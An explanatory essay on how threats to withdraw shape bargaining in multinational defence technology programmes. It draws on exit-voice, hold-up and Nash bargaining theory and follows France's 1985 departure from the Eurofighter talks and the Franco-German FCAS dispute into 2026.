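# Withdrawal Threats and Exit from Joint Strategic Technology Programmes

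## How the option to leave shapes bargaining between partners

A joint programme is a technology project that several states pay for, build and use under an agreement. European governments have built fighter aircraft and the Galileo satellite-navigation system this way. The International Space Station is a joint programme of the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada, and the F-35 fighter is an American design that eight partner countries helped to pay for. Members sometimes leave such programmes, but more often they threaten to, and occasionally the others expel a member. Even when nobody leaves, the possibility of leaving affects who pays, who gets the work and whose requirements are adopted. Members of a joint project to build advanced AI would face the same difficulty, though what a departing member could take with it would be different.

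States usually share a programme to save money. Designing a combat aircraft costs roughly the same whether a country then buys 100 of them or 400. If the design costs 20 billion and one air force buys 200 aircraft, each aircraft carries 100 million of design cost. If a second air force also buys 200, the figure falls to 50 million. Real savings are smaller because partners duplicate factories and disagree over specifications. States also join to get something they lack, such as a launch site or an engine maker, and to secure a market, since every member is a likely customer. In return, each member wants workshare, the part of the programme's paid work that goes to its own industry. Governments also use shared projects to bind allies, and a defence minister can protect a project from the finance ministry more easily when cancelling it would break a promise to a neighbour.

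### Threat, notice, exit and exclusion

Press reports tend to use the word "withdrawal" for four different events. The least binding is a threat, in which a minister says that the country will leave unless its partners give way on, say, the weight of an aircraft. The threat changes no obligations, and the minister can drop it a month later.

A member gives formal notice by writing to the others under the agreement's withdrawal clause, which starts a notice period. Until that period ends, the member normally still owes its contributions and keeps its seat. Notice can become part of the bargaining, because a government may retract it if the partners offer enough and the agreement allows it.

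A member actually exits when it carries out its own decision to stop taking part, by ending its payments, bringing its engineers home and giving up its votes. A government can stop paying without ever giving notice, or continue working long after giving it.

Exclusion is the loss of membership or access through the other members' decision or rules. The United States, for example, removed Turkey from the F-35 programme. Exit from one body can also lead to exclusion from another, as when Britain lost access to Galileo's secure service after choosing to leave the European Union.

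A member that threatens to withdraw or gives notice still has leverage, but it loses that leverage once it leaves. The other members also have leverage if they can exclude a difficult partner and finish the work without it.

### What a leaver takes and what it loses

When a partner leaves, a state with a factory, test rig or ground station on its own soil will usually keep it, whatever the agreement provides, and the other side loses it. Design knowledge can stay with both sides, because a leaver can copy drawings and software and leave the originals in place. Agreements commonly divide this knowledge into background knowledge, which a partner brought into the project, and foreground knowledge, which the project produced. A departing member generally keeps its own background knowledge but has to argue over the foreground knowledge. Even with every file, it may lack design authority, meaning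 the right and the knowledge to decide on and change a system's design. It can then build the system as drawn but do little else with it.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by doing the work and that documents do not fully convey. A partner that leaves and recalls its engineers regains their tacit knowledge and removes it from the project, but only for the parts they worked on. A team that has spent ten years on wings, for example, will not have learned how to build a radar. Disputes over workshare are therefore about more than jobs, because a partner that does the difficult work is better placed to leave later.

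A partner that leaves a programme keeps satellite signals, software updates and spare parts only as long as the operator continues to supply them. It may lose them within a day. It seldom gets back the money it paid in, because most of that money has been spent on salaries and materials. It may also owe more, for instance towards contracts that the remaining partners now have to cancel.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

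*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the standard account of leaving and complaining. It deals with firms, organisations and states in decline, where a dissatisfied customer or member can leave (exit) or try to change things from inside (voice). Exit often takes little effort, as when a shopper picks another brand. Voice takes time, effort and sometimes money, and it may fail.

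Easy exit can therefore weaken voice. People who could fix an organisation by complaining will often take the easier course and leave, and those who care most about quality tend to leave first. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the railways kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. The shippers who would have protested loudest had moved their goods to the roads, and public money meant the railways could keep running without their business.

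Yet Hirschman also held that voice works better when backed by a believable threat of exit, since managers can ignore a complaint from someone who has nowhere to go. The option to leave therefore makes members less willing to argue but gives their arguments more weight, so voice works best when exit is possible but not too easy. Loyalty helps to maintain this balance. An attached member tries voice before leaving, and its eventual threat to go gets attention because everyone knows that it would rather stay.

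Hirschman's account fits joint programmes, with one large difference. Losing one shipper has little effect on a railway, but a four-nation programme that loses a member may lose a quarter of its orders, and everyone knows who left and why. Exit and voice are therefore much harder to separate than they are for a shop's customers, because threatening to leave is the strongest form of voice. The other half of Hirschman's argument still applies, in that a government with a national design in reserve has less reason to spend two years repairing a common specification, while a member that cannot leave has every reason to argue, delay its payments and use its veto.

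### Hold-up, and who decides when the contract is silent

A state looking for partners can often choose among several, but after some years of joint work it has factories, trained staff and a budget that suit only that project. The economist Oliver Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation". His fellow Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, in a profile of Williamson by the bank UBS, explained it with the example of a coal mine. At first, many power companies compete to build a plant beside the mine. Once one of them has built there, that company and the mine's owner have only each other to deal with.

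The option to leave makes hold-up possible, in which one partner demands better terms after another has made investments that are worth little outside the project. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printing press that its owner leases to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The owner breaks even, since running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off its purchase costs $4,000. Once the press is in place, moving it elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day, and the best offer from another local publisher is $3,500. The first publisher can therefore cut its payment to a little over $3,500, saving almost $2,000 a day, and the owner will still do better to accept than to switch. Without a second publisher, the owner could lose up to $3,000 a day, because it would accept anything above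 $2,500 rather than move the press.

The press owner can also threaten to withdraw. A newspaper that misses a day's edition loses a great deal, and the loss would come before a court could rule. The threat to pull out the press is therefore believable, even though carrying it out would break the contract and a court might forbid it. The same reasoning applies with some force to governments, because a state that stops work on a shared satellite is harder to sue than a printer.

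The risk of hold-up also wastes resources before anyone attempts it. Klein and colleagues noted that the publisher may pay for standby facilities that would otherwise not be worth having, and that both sides will choose less specialised equipment to avoid getting locked in. The two main remedies they saw were for one firm to buy the other, or for the two to rely on a long-term contract, enforced either by the courts or by the prospect of losing future business.

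No contract covers everything, and Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, based their theory on what contracts leave out. They thought earlier accounts, including Williamson's, did not explain why a supplier who is opportunistic as an independent owner would behave any better as an employee. They argued that a merger changes who decides matters the contract does not cover. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, the book sells well, and the contract does not mention a second print run. The owner of the press decides whether there will be one, and can charge for agreeing to it. Grossman and Hart define ownership as holding these residual rights of control, which are all the rights over an asset that the contract has not given to somebody else.

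Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that signs a long contract with the coal mine next door. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, but the contract does not mention it. The mine may supply high-ash coal and demand a high price for anything cleaner. If the plant owned the mine, it could order the cleaner coal. But the mine manager, as an employee, would have less reason to come up with new ideas, because he or she would need permission to try them and would expect the owner to take part of the gain.

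Hart added that control of an asset brings bargaining power only to the extent that other people can operate it, which matters a good deal for advanced technology. If only the present manager can run a mine, buying it is of little use, because the manager can demand a huge rise in salary and hold up the new owner as easily as before.

An agreement between states has more gaps than a coal contract. The programme may run for forty years, and the states cannot foresee a war, a new export customer or a technology that does not yet exist. When one of these arrives, the state that owns the production line, the control centre or the encryption keys decides what to do, and the others have to bargain with it. Firms most readily solve this problem by buying their partner. States cannot, so they must either divide the assets carefully at the start or pay for duplicates.

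### A worked bargain

To see how much the ability to leave is worth, suppose a project will be worth 100 to two partners together. Each partner's outside option is what it would have if it left, whether a national design, another partner or nothing. The first partner's outside option is worth 10 and the second's is worth 30.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950 that economists still use. As Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, set it out, the partners choose the division that makes the following product as large as possible:

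(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the partners get from the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without one. With a fixed sum to divide, the product is largest when both gains are equal. So each partner first receives its fallback, and the two then split the rest equally. In the example, the fallbacks total 40, so each partner gets 30 of the remaining 60, and they end with 40 and 60.

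If the second partner spends 15 on its alternative, perhaps by funding a national prototype, its outside option rises from 30 to 70. The two outside options now total 80, which leaves only 20 of the project's 100 to share, and the split becomes 20 and 80. The second partner has spent 15 to gain 20. Together, the partners are 15 worse off, because the project is still worth 100 and the prototype is never used.

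That calculation uses the outside options as d₁ and d₂, but they may not belong there. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two partners who take turns making offers, and who settle either because they dislike delay or because they fear the talks will break down. If delay is the only pressure, two equally patient partners split the 100 in half. A threat by the second partner to leave for an alternative worth 30 changes nothing, because the first partner can see that leaving would mean giving up 50 to get 30. Under this rule, an outside option matters only if it is worth more than the share already on offer. If the alternative is worth 70, the second partner would leave if offered anything less. The first partner therefore concedes exactly 70 and keeps 30, which is still better than its own outside option of 10.

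| Second partner's outside option | Split under Nash's rule, with outside options as fallbacks | Split if an outside option counts only when it beats the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 / 60 | 50 / 50 |
| 45 | 32.5 / 67.5 | 50 / 50 |
| 70 | 20 / 80 | 30 / 70 |

Raising the value of its alternative from 30 to 70 gains the second partner 20 under either rule, which is more than the 15 it spends. The rules give different results in the middle row, where a half-finished alternative worth 45 gains its owner 7.5 under Nash's rule and nothing under the other. Whether a modest national research effort gives a government any leverage therefore depends on which rule is closer to real bargaining, and experimenters have tested both in the laboratory.

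In theory, the fallback that belongs in Nash's bargaining formula depends on what is pushing the partners to agree. If the main danger is that an outside event ends the talks, such as a government falling or a parliament cutting the money, the fallback is what each side would have after the collapse. If the main pressure is lost time, the fallback is what each side has while the talks continue. Binmore and colleagues, in their 1989 survey, gave the example of a strike, where the fallback is what the firm and the workers live on while it lasts. For two air forces, it would be the old aircraft they keep flying in the meantime. When lost time is the main pressure, the more patient partner gets a larger share. If each year of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 per cent for one partner and 5 per cent for the other, and offers follow each other quickly, the first gets a third of the total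 and the second gets two thirds.

These results depend on the assumption that a partner can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. The same survey reports that if a partner can instead leave as soon as the other side refuses its proposal, the model has several solutions, and the threat of a final offer works in only some of them. If three reasonably patient partners take turns making offers, almost any division can hold. Most joint programmes have three or more members, and a member's outside option is often another partnership whose terms are still being negotiated. The calculations are therefore a decent guide to which way a better alternative moves a bargain, but not a forecast of the split.

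Hold-up fits into the same framework. Suppose one partner can build a specialised test facility that costs 30 and raises the joint value of the project by 50. The partners will bargain over the extra 50 after the investor has paid for the facility, and if the facility is useless outside the project, they will split that 50 equally. The investor pays 30, receives 25 and loses 5. Because it foresees this loss, it does not invest, and the project forgoes a net gain of 20.

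If the partners can describe the investment in a contract, the other partner can agree to pay 10 towards the cost, and both come out ahead. Hart made the same point about the power plant's choice of site, and added that the problem lies with investments that can't be written into a contract, such as effort, ideas and the quality of a team. Even without such a contract, the investment pays if the facility also raises the investor's outside option by more than 10, because the investor's share of the gain under Nash's rule then rises above 30. This gives every member a reason to prefer work that would also be useful at home, even where a more specialised design would serve the programme better.

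### When to believe a threat

All of this depends on whether the partners believe that a member would leave. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguishes two kinds of threat. The first tells the other side what one would do anyway. A state that refuses 60 because it has an alternative worth 70 is making this kind of threat, and it needs only to show its partners the figures. The second is a threat to do something that would hurt the threatener, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Opponents can dismiss such a threat as "mere bombast", in the words of Binmore and colleagues, unless the threatener has changed its own incentives so that it would prefer to carry it out.

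Schelling described several ways for negotiators to bind themselves to a demand. A negotiator can stake a reputation on the outcome, or point to other negotiations that a concession now would harm. A government can accept instructions from its legislature that it has no time to change, or make public statements that stir up opinion at home until it cannot concede. In the example, the second partner has an outside option of 30, the first offers 50, and the second threatens to leave unless it gets 65. It is bluffing, because 50 is better than 30. Then its prime minister tells parliament that the country will never take less than 65, and backing down would now reduce the government's payoff by 25. Accepting 50 would leave it with only 25, while leaving would give it 30, so the threat is now real even though the outside option has not improved.

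This tactic is dangerous because both sides can use it. If the first partner's government has meanwhile publicly vowed to keep half, the two commitments cannot both be met. Schelling warned of this kind of stalemate. The programme breaks up and the partners fall back on 10 and 30, losing 60 between them.

A threat to leave is credible if the partner making it would be better off carrying it out should the others refuse its demands. The threat need not hurt the others more than it hurts the leaver. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lecture notes on deterrence, argues against the common belief that it must. The leaver has to compare its alternative, minus the cost of finishing it, the harm from years without the equipment and any exit payments, with the terms on offer, minus what it would lose by backing down. Money already spent does not affect the comparison, because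 it is gone either way.

Whether a state eventually left a programme is weak evidence of whether its threat to leave was credible. It may have stayed because a credible threat got it what it wanted, or left after a bluff because its public statements had made it too hard to back down. Better evidence is whether, at the time of the threat, the state had a funded alternative design or another partner willing to sign, or had only made public statements.

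## France and the European fighter, 1983 to 1985

When five European governments discussed building a fighter together between 1983 and 1985, France was already working on its own design. Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain had experimental work and strongly wanted to share costs, but they did not agree to go on without France until the last weeks of the talks. The talks led to two aircraft, the French Rafale and the four-nation Eurofighter Typhoon.

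*Eurofighter Typhoon* (Ritchie 2025), a detailed account published by the Royal Air Force's historical branch, follows the talks through British minutes and letters and reprints several of them. These papers are good evidence of what each delegation proposed, but weaker evidence of French motives, which British officials often had to guess.

### Dassault's prototype and the start of the talks

Dassault, France's maker of combat aircraft, had already worked with British Aerospace and the German company MBB on a design for a European Combat Aircraft. The three broadly agreed on a twin-engined aircraft with a triangular wing and small foreplanes near the nose. The project collapsed in 1981 over money, the air forces' differing requirements, and French disagreements with the others about who would lead and whose engine to use. The disputes over leadership and the engine came back in the new talks.

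Dassault was meanwhile developing its own experimental aircraft, the ACX, which became the Rafale. Theatrum Belli's *L'épopée du Rafale* dates the first studies to 1978 and the start of construction to March 1984, during the five-nation talks.

British Aerospace was also building a demonstrator, but it was a poorer fallback. British ministers had publicly discouraged an all-British fighter in 1982. The German government, anxious to treat London and Paris alike, then pressed MBB to leave the British project, as Keith Hayward reported in The Aviation Historian. In January 1983, the month Michael Heseltine became defence secretary, air staff officers learnt that they were unlikely to get a new fighter except through a multinational programme. Heseltine reckoned that a national aircraft would cost Britain 15 to 20 per cent more than a joint one over the whole programme. He also expected the partners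 to want 800 to 1,000 aircraft between them and to sell nearly as many abroad. Ritchie judged that by late 1984 only France could realistically consider going alone.

Delay also hurt France less. Dassault was still selling the Mirage 2000, and each year without a European rival meant more sales. British Aerospace faced a shrinking workload as production of the Tornado, its previous joint aircraft, ran down. In March 1985 the British ambassador in Paris warned that the French were using the negotiations to bring the ACX to the point where other countries might adopt it. France could therefore wait longer and had the better outside option, so bargaining theory would predict that it could hold out for good terms.

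The early meetings went slowly. The five air staffs first met in Paris on 29 April 1983. At the London meeting in October, the French officer said he could neither draft nor sign a common requirement. His French colleagues came to Madrid in November without authority to negotiate, and got it later that month only after four long telephone calls to Paris. British officials came to suspect deliberate delay. Divisions within the French government, for which there is some evidence, could also explain the delay.

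### The quarrel over a quarter of a tonne

The governments argued longest about empty weight, roughly the weight of an aircraft without fuel, weapons or a pilot. Heseltine's military advisers wanted about 10.5 tonnes and the French at first wanted 8.5. In Madrid in July 1984, Heseltine and the French defence minister, Charles Hernu, settled on 9.5. Ministers used weight as a rough measure of cost because heavier fighters usually carry more equipment and cost more.

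In October 1984 the five air force chiefs signed a joint statement of the performance they needed. Within weeks, the manufacturers reported that no 9.5-tonne aircraft could provide it. Britain wanted to keep the performance and allow 9.75 tonnes, and the other three countries eventually agreed, while France wanted to keep the weight and relax the performance. Heseltine found it hard to believe that 250 kilograms should be decisive. His air marshals replied that the difference would be about 750 kilograms once the aircraft was in service, because the French figure already included room for growth and the other companies' figure did not.

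Weight affected the choice of engine and wing. A larger wing carries less weight per square metre, so the aircraft can turn more tightly, and a more powerful engine helps it keep its speed in the turn. The other four air forces wanted this agility to fight the new Soviet fighters. The French cared more about attacking ground targets and wanted a version for aircraft carriers. They pointed out that the catapult, arrestor gear, deck and lift of the carrier *Foch* limited how heavy the aircraft could be. The others answered that the French navy had not signed the joint requirement.

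Both sides also had industrial reasons for the engine they preferred. According to Hayward, the French government was determined to strengthen the engine maker Snecma, whose new M88 was at the smaller end of the range. Britain wanted a larger engine, partly because it hoped to use it in its Tornado interceptors as well.

Ritchie's documents show that the figures nevertheless moved closer together. The table gives each engine's thrust in kilonewtons and the wing area in square metres.

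| Date | France | Britain, Germany and Italy |
|---|---|---|
| November 1984 | 80–82 kN, 47.5 m² | 90 kN, 50 m² |
| 18 June 1985 | 84 kN | 91.7 kN |
| 23 July 1985 | 87 kN, 49 m² | 90 kN, 50 m² |

Heseltine and the German defence minister, Manfred Wörner, had privately agreed to go as low as 89 kilonewtons of engine thrust and 49.5 square metres of wing area. That left a gap of two kilonewtons and half a square metre, which the five governments could probably have closed if they had agreed on everything else. The heads of the four other aircraft companies had already told ministers in June that the technical arguments were really about Dassault's wish to lead the project.

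The French had a point about weight. In June they had argued that an engine as powerful as the British wanted would not fit within the weight limit. In January 1986, after France had left, the four remaining companies calculated that an aircraft meeting the full requirement would weigh about 10.5 tonnes. Their governments took until 1988 to agree on a contractual maximum of 10 tonnes, with a list of permitted exceptions.

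### Leadership, workshare and the 46 per cent

At a meeting in London on 17 and 18 June 1985, the French delegation asked for a French technical director and a joint design office in Paris that would be responsible for fitting the whole aircraft together. In exchange, they offered Britain leadership of one of the two industrial groups. Heseltine refused because the arrangement would have given France most of the design authority. He wanted an equal partnership, although his first choice for the headquarters was London.

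Dassault had by then spent months avoiding detailed technical talks with the other companies. It told Wörner that it should lead the project, and that French state rules prevented it from sharing data until the governments had signed binding commitments. Neither Wörner nor Heseltine believed this explanation. Dassault still had a commercial reason to insist on commitments first, since it could not take back drawings once its rivals had copied them, and it might yet build the ACX alone.

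Britain and Germany asked the governments to order their companies to cooperate, but the French armaments director declined to instruct Dassault. *Fighter Jets* (2015), a comparison of how European governments choose combat aircraft, names the relative autonomy of the military aerospace sector as one of two main influences on those decisions. The exchange fits that explanation well.

According to many later accounts, France demanded 46 per cent of the work. The EurAsian Times (2026), for example, reported that this would have left only 54 per cent for the other four countries. The British minutes give very different numbers. Heseltine told the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, on 18 June that the ministers were moving towards giving Britain, France and Germany 24.5 per cent each of the development work, Italy 16.5 per cent and Spain 10 per cent.

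France asked for a larger share, arguing that its navy would buy additional aircraft, but did not rule out leaving the matter until the partners divided up production. On 23 July its representative reopened the question of shares, and a German proposal that week again gave the three largest partners a quarter each. A French share of 46 per cent may have been mentioned at another point in the talks, and British Aerospace expected Dassault to ask for a disproportionate share. But 46 per cent was not the offer ministers were discussing that summer, and the demand for a Paris design office is a better documented reason for the break.

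### How the others prepared to go on alone

Britain could not credibly threaten to proceed without France until Germany was willing to join it. Chancellor Helmut Kohl gave high priority to relations with Paris, and Wörner at first sided with France on the aircraft's weight. At a ministerial meeting in Rome on 16 May 1985, Wörner refused to go above 9.5 tonnes. The Italians and Spaniards wavered, leaving Heseltine isolated.

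Over the next month, Wörner's air staff and engineers persuaded him that 9.5 tonnes would limit the aircraft too much. On 8 June the heads of the British, German, Italian and Spanish companies wrote to their ministers that they had agreed on a design and on how to manage the work. They recommended telling the French to decide, while leaving them free to join. The four countries now had a usable alternative to the five-nation project.

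Ten days later, the ministers agreed to make one more attempt at a common solution and set a deadline of 15 July. Heseltine reported wording that implied that, if they found none, "those nations able to agree on a common project will go ahead". This gave Kohl's government a last chance to include France, but France could no longer stop the project by refusing to agree.

France asked for more time. Its air force chief wanted to revisit the joint requirement, and Dassault proposed nine more months of feasibility studies followed by nine months of detailed definition. Britain invited all five air forces to compare the rival designs in simulators at Warton on 8 and 9 July. German and Italian delegates accepted and came away convinced that the fighter needed the larger wing and engine. The French asked for another six months to a year of study.

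The deadline passed without agreement, but Wörner still did not want a break with France. He proposed another compromise on 23 July, which the French rejected, and went to Paris the next day to explain it to President François Mitterrand. He also assured Heseltine that the German official at the next meeting would have authority to sign, whatever France did. Heseltine gave him the same promise, and Thatcher approved the British position on 31 July.

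The national armaments directors met in Turin on 1 August and talked into the early hours of the next day. The others could not reach a compromise with France, and Spain was not ready to commit. Britain, Germany and Italy signed for an aircraft of 9.75 tonnes with 90-kilonewton engines and a wing of 50 square metres. Britain and Germany took 38 per cent of the work each and Italy took 24 per cent. The three countries gave France and Spain until 15 August to express continued interest, and promised to adjust the shares if either joined.

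Thatcher, two of her ministers and British Aerospace all contacted the Spanish within a day. Spain's government could not meet during the holidays, so Spain obtained an extension to 28 August, and it signed on 12 September. France let the deadline pass. By 1988 Britain and Germany each had 33 per cent of the project, Italy had 21 and Spain had 13, so all four had a larger share of the project and its cost than they would have had with France.

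### Whether France left or was left behind

Historians usually write that France withdrew. Droit (2010), in *L'European Fighter Aircraft*, dates the decision to 1 August 1985 and attributes the failure mainly to differing military requirements and the difficulty of reconciling national sovereignty with cooperation. IRSEM's *27 mars 1994 : vol inaugural de l'Eurofighter 2000 Typhoon* (2025), a short French military history, dates the decision to July and mentions France's wish for a lighter, carrier-capable aircraft with M88 engines.

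France's departure was less formal than the word "withdrew" suggests. The five countries had carried out studies and signed a joint requirement, but they had not yet agreed to develop an aircraft. The remaining partners signed their first general memorandum only in October 1986. France had no membership to give up, so it gave no notice and faced no exit payment.

The Turin agreement also seems to have surprised the French. The British embassy reported that Paris seemed "slightly stunned". On the first day of the Turin meeting, the French prime minister told Thatcher that his country's "technicians" opposed the joint fighter but that Mitterrand strongly supported it. Mitterrand later wrote to Kohl that he could only regret the failure. IRIS's *SCAF* (2026) cited this letter when the next Franco-German fighter project collapsed in June 2026.

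France's partners gave it two weeks to accept the Turin terms, which were close to the German compromise it had rejected in July. France chose not to join on those terms. In October Mitterrand proposed that each side's industry take part in the other's fighter. British and German ministers asked for specific proposals but received only general ones, and the French government that took office in 1986 had other priorities and let the idea drop.

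The prototype had made a French departure credible, which won France concessions for a time. To keep France in, Britain had moved a full tonne towards the French position on weight and accepted a less agile aircraft. The concessions stopped once the other countries had a project they could pursue without France and expected French membership to cause further delay. Some French influence on the design outlasted the break. Heseltine had intended to return to a larger wing and engine if France stayed out, but Germany held the three signatories to its own compromise.

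### What each side took and paid

When France left, it kept its prototype, its engine and the know-how Dassault had declined to share. The other four countries lost French orders and access to Dassault's export markets, but they kept a design of their own and did not have to replace a French factory or engineering team.

A later departure would have cost much more. Before Britain committed to full development in 1988, its defence ministry worked out what leaving would cost. A departing partner would have to give three months' notice, wind down its own industry's work, and pay for transferring production equipment if the others wanted it. Its liability would not exceed its declared share of the development cost, which for Britain was a little under £1.8 billion.

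If Britain left in mid-1991 and the others continued, officials expected it to pay about £350 million on top of the £270 million already spent. If its departure ended the programme, they expected it to pay only a further £200 million. Ministers saw the severe exit terms as an advantage because they would also discourage Germany, Italy and Spain from leaving.

The same papers put Britain's cost at £6.55 billion for development and 200 aircraft, or nearly £33 million per aircraft at 1986/87 prices. Development accounted for £1.8 billion of this, compared with £2.75 billion for a British fighter, the P120. If £1.8 billion paid for a third of the work, the four countries together planned to spend about £5.5 billion on development, twice the estimate for the P120.

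In *Question écrite n° 61153*, the French deputy Maujouan du Gasset put the cost of developing the Rafale at 40 billion francs in 1992, and the defence ministry did not dispute the figure in its reply. That was roughly £4 billion at the exchange rate then. Adjusted for inflation, this is far above Britain's planned share of the Eurofighter and fairly close to the estimate for the P120. All these figures were forecasts made before the Rafale or the Eurofighter was in service, and Ritchie reports that France's final bill was far larger than it had first expected. He adds that the French kept looking for partners, and approached Spain without success in 1987 and 1988.

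Going alone did not get France its fighter sooner. France had wanted the aircraft in service in 1995, but months after Turin, Voilquin (1985), in *Défense, section « Air »*, warned the French Senate that inadequate budgets were leading to a three-year delay, which would lose export sales. A Rafale prototype flew in May 1991, almost three years before the first Eurofighter, but the aircraft became operational with the French navy only in 2004 and with the air force in 2006. The Typhoon entered service in 2003, according to the encyclopedia entry *Eurofighter Typhoon*. The four nations had also aimed for the mid-1990s, so both sides missed their original target by most of a decade.

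The Eurofighter's remaining members contributed a good deal to its delays. Britain and Germany argued until 1990 over which radar to fit, and IRSEM blames later delays and extra costs partly on the decision to give each country its own assembly line. In 1992, the French ministry told Maujouan du Gasset that the German defence minister apparently wanted to stop development and start on a lighter, cheaper aircraft, close to what France had originally wanted. The four relaunched the project that December. Ritchie concludes that the Eurofighter probably benefited from France's departure, since a fifth partner would have multiplied these disputes and a French exit after 1989 would have done more damage.

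French governments have defended the decision to leave mainly on military grounds. Jean-Yves Le Drian, then defence minister, wrote in the armament engineers' magazine CAIA (2015) that France had left to keep its requirement for an aircraft that could perform several roles and operate from carriers. The Rafale does both, but the 1985 Turin design would not have met the carrier requirement.

Dassault has put more weight on management. Its head told the journalist Gilbert Sedbon in the 1990s that the best-qualified European company should do the job on any future joint aircraft and that "there must be one boss". The company's chief executive similarly told the Assemblée nationale in April 2025 that a fighter needs a prime contractor able to keep its commitments to the customer, and that the purpose is to give the armed forces superiority, not to keep factories busy. This is a serious objection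 to dividing work by nationality, although Dassault has an interest in making it because it expects to lead.

Heseltine argued against separate programmes on export grounds, telling Hernu's successor, Paul Quilès, in November 1985 that European industry would now waste 20 years selling similar aircraft to the same customers. 19FortyFive's *France Left Europe’s Joint Fighter Program to Build the Dassault Rafale Alone* argued in June 2026 that the Rafale's export record had proved France right. But the Rafale found its first foreign buyer, Egypt, only in 2015, and its sales do not show how many aircraft a single European fighter would have sold. Austria, Saudi Arabia, Oman and Kuwait bought the Typhoon, and Qatar bought both aircraft.

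## The Franco-German fighter that ended in June 2026

Thirty-two years after the Turin meeting, France and Germany tried again to build a fighter together when President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in July 2017. Spain joined in 2019. The main component was a crewed fighter to succeed the Rafale and the Eurofighter from about 2040. It would fly with drones, connected by a secure data network called the combat cloud. Estimates put the cost of the whole system at about 100 billion euros. In June 2026 the French and German leaders gave up on the fighter, and neither country had secured a new partner.

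### Who was in charge of the fighter

The partners divided FCAS into seven areas: the fighter, the engine, the drones, the combat cloud, simulation, stealth and sensors. One company led each area, with another as its main partner. The French senators Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret (2020), in *Rapport d'information n° 642 (2019-2020)*, attributed this structure to problems with an earlier joint project, the A400M transport aircraft. Under the "best athlete" rule, each job went to a lead company that had already proved it could do it. Dassault therefore led the fighter and Airbus led the combat cloud. A framework agreement of June 2019 also made France the lead nation, as the French government told the Assemblée nationale.

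Spain's arrival upset this arrangement. Airbus already represented Germany on the fighter, and its Spanish branch now represented Spain. *How FCAS can move forward*, a paper from the German foreign-policy institute DGAP, describes Dassault's view that the two Airbus companies could outvote it even though it led the work. Dassault wanted real authority over the aircraft, including the right to choose suppliers. Airbus refused to be a subcontractor when Germany and Spain were to pay for two thirds of the next phase.

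In March 2021, Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, used the flight-control system, which keeps a fighter stable and safe, to illustrate his objections to German and Spanish demands before the French Senate. Dassault specialises in these systems. According to The Restless Technophile's *Dassault CEO shoots down German-Spanish demands over FCAS* (2021), he complained that Germany and Spain each wanted a third of the work and to duplicate the expertise at Airbus sites in both countries. Airbus's own flight-control team was in Toulouse, France. Germany was also asking for joint design authority over the cockpit displays, the stealth design and the mission system.

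Duplicating a skill that a partner already has makes more sense for a country that may one day have to manage without France, though it is wasteful if the partnership lasts. When the Bundestag, the German parliament, released 77.5 million euros for FCAS in February 2020, it told the government to define key national technologies and guarantee that Germany could design and produce them. Dassault could reasonably see this as a demand that it help train a competitor.

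### Who could see and reuse the design

French and German companies were used to different rules on intellectual property. French manufacturers traditionally keep the rights to equipment they develop, though the state supervises its use, as Meta-Defense's *Intellectual property issues threaten the FCAS program* (2021) explains. Airbus usually shared its rights when it sold to the German government, according to Defense News' *Companies seek end to haggling over FCAS rights with fresh offer* (2021).

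Trappier wanted to protect Dassault's background knowledge. The German defence ministry insisted on "unrestricted access to the results of the jointly financed research", as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Germany, France, Spain aim for fighter jet agreement next week*.

These positions can conflict because background and foreground knowledge are hard to separate. Suppose Germany wants to change the flight-control software in 2055 so that the aircraft can carry a new missile. It needs the code, which the project paid for. It also needs to know why the engineers wrote it that way, and their reasons may come from tests that Dassault ran on the Rafale. The German research institute SWP (2021) called an agreement on these rights essential and asked how much of their processes and know-how the companies should have to disclose.

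Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret recommended protecting the knowledge each company brought to the programme (the "background") and sharing enough of the knowledge developed within it (the "foreground") for every country to maintain and modify the aircraft in service. The governments and companies settled the intellectual property question on 14 May 2021, according to SLDinfo's *FCAS Next Steps* (2021). A source told SLDinfo that when German deputies approved the next round of funding, they insisted that Germany keep its rights to key German technology.

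The partners do not appear to have published the clauses they agreed. If these follow the senators' recommendation, Dassault keeps its Rafale know-how, Airbus keeps what it brought, and each country can use the results of the studies they all paid for. But the senators were thinking of countries that would operate the same aircraft, so their principle does not settle whether Airbus may use the joint studies to design a rival to Dassault's next fighter. That question is now more pressing. In hindsight, Dassault's caution looks as sensible as it did in 1985.

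### Short contracts and a slow end

FCAS was easy to leave because it was funded through a series of small contracts. The first two were worth 65 million and 155 million euros, which Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret thought too little to stop the partners from turning back. They proposed a single agreement running to 2025 or 2026, and Trappier had also called for a larger commitment. Each new contract gave every government a chance to stop, and because the Bundestag must approve any military contract above 25 million euros, it also gave German deputies a chance to add conditions.

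The next phase had a reported budget of 3.5 billion euros. The ministers missed a deadline at the end of April 2021, but the Bundestag approved the budget in June and the three states signed their agreement that summer, according to the FCAS Forum, a discussion group on the project. Dassault and Airbus did not agree on terms with each other until December 2022. Le Journal de l'Aviation reported that Dassault had wanted to protect its position as prime contractor, and that the first flight of a demonstrator had slipped from 2027 to 2029. Jennings reported in *Partners sign FCAS/SCAF demonstrator deal* that Dassault remained lead partner, so holding out had protected its position, but only for that phase.

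The same quarrel resumed in 2025, when the companies began discussing the phase leading to the demonstrator's flight. That December, the French government told the deputy Rimbert that both companies saw a need to clarify who was responsible for what (*Négociations relatives au SCAF*). In March 2026, Trappier told reporters that Airbus wanted something close to the Eurofighter's industrial model, which he rejected (Barone, 2026, *SCAF’s question mark*).

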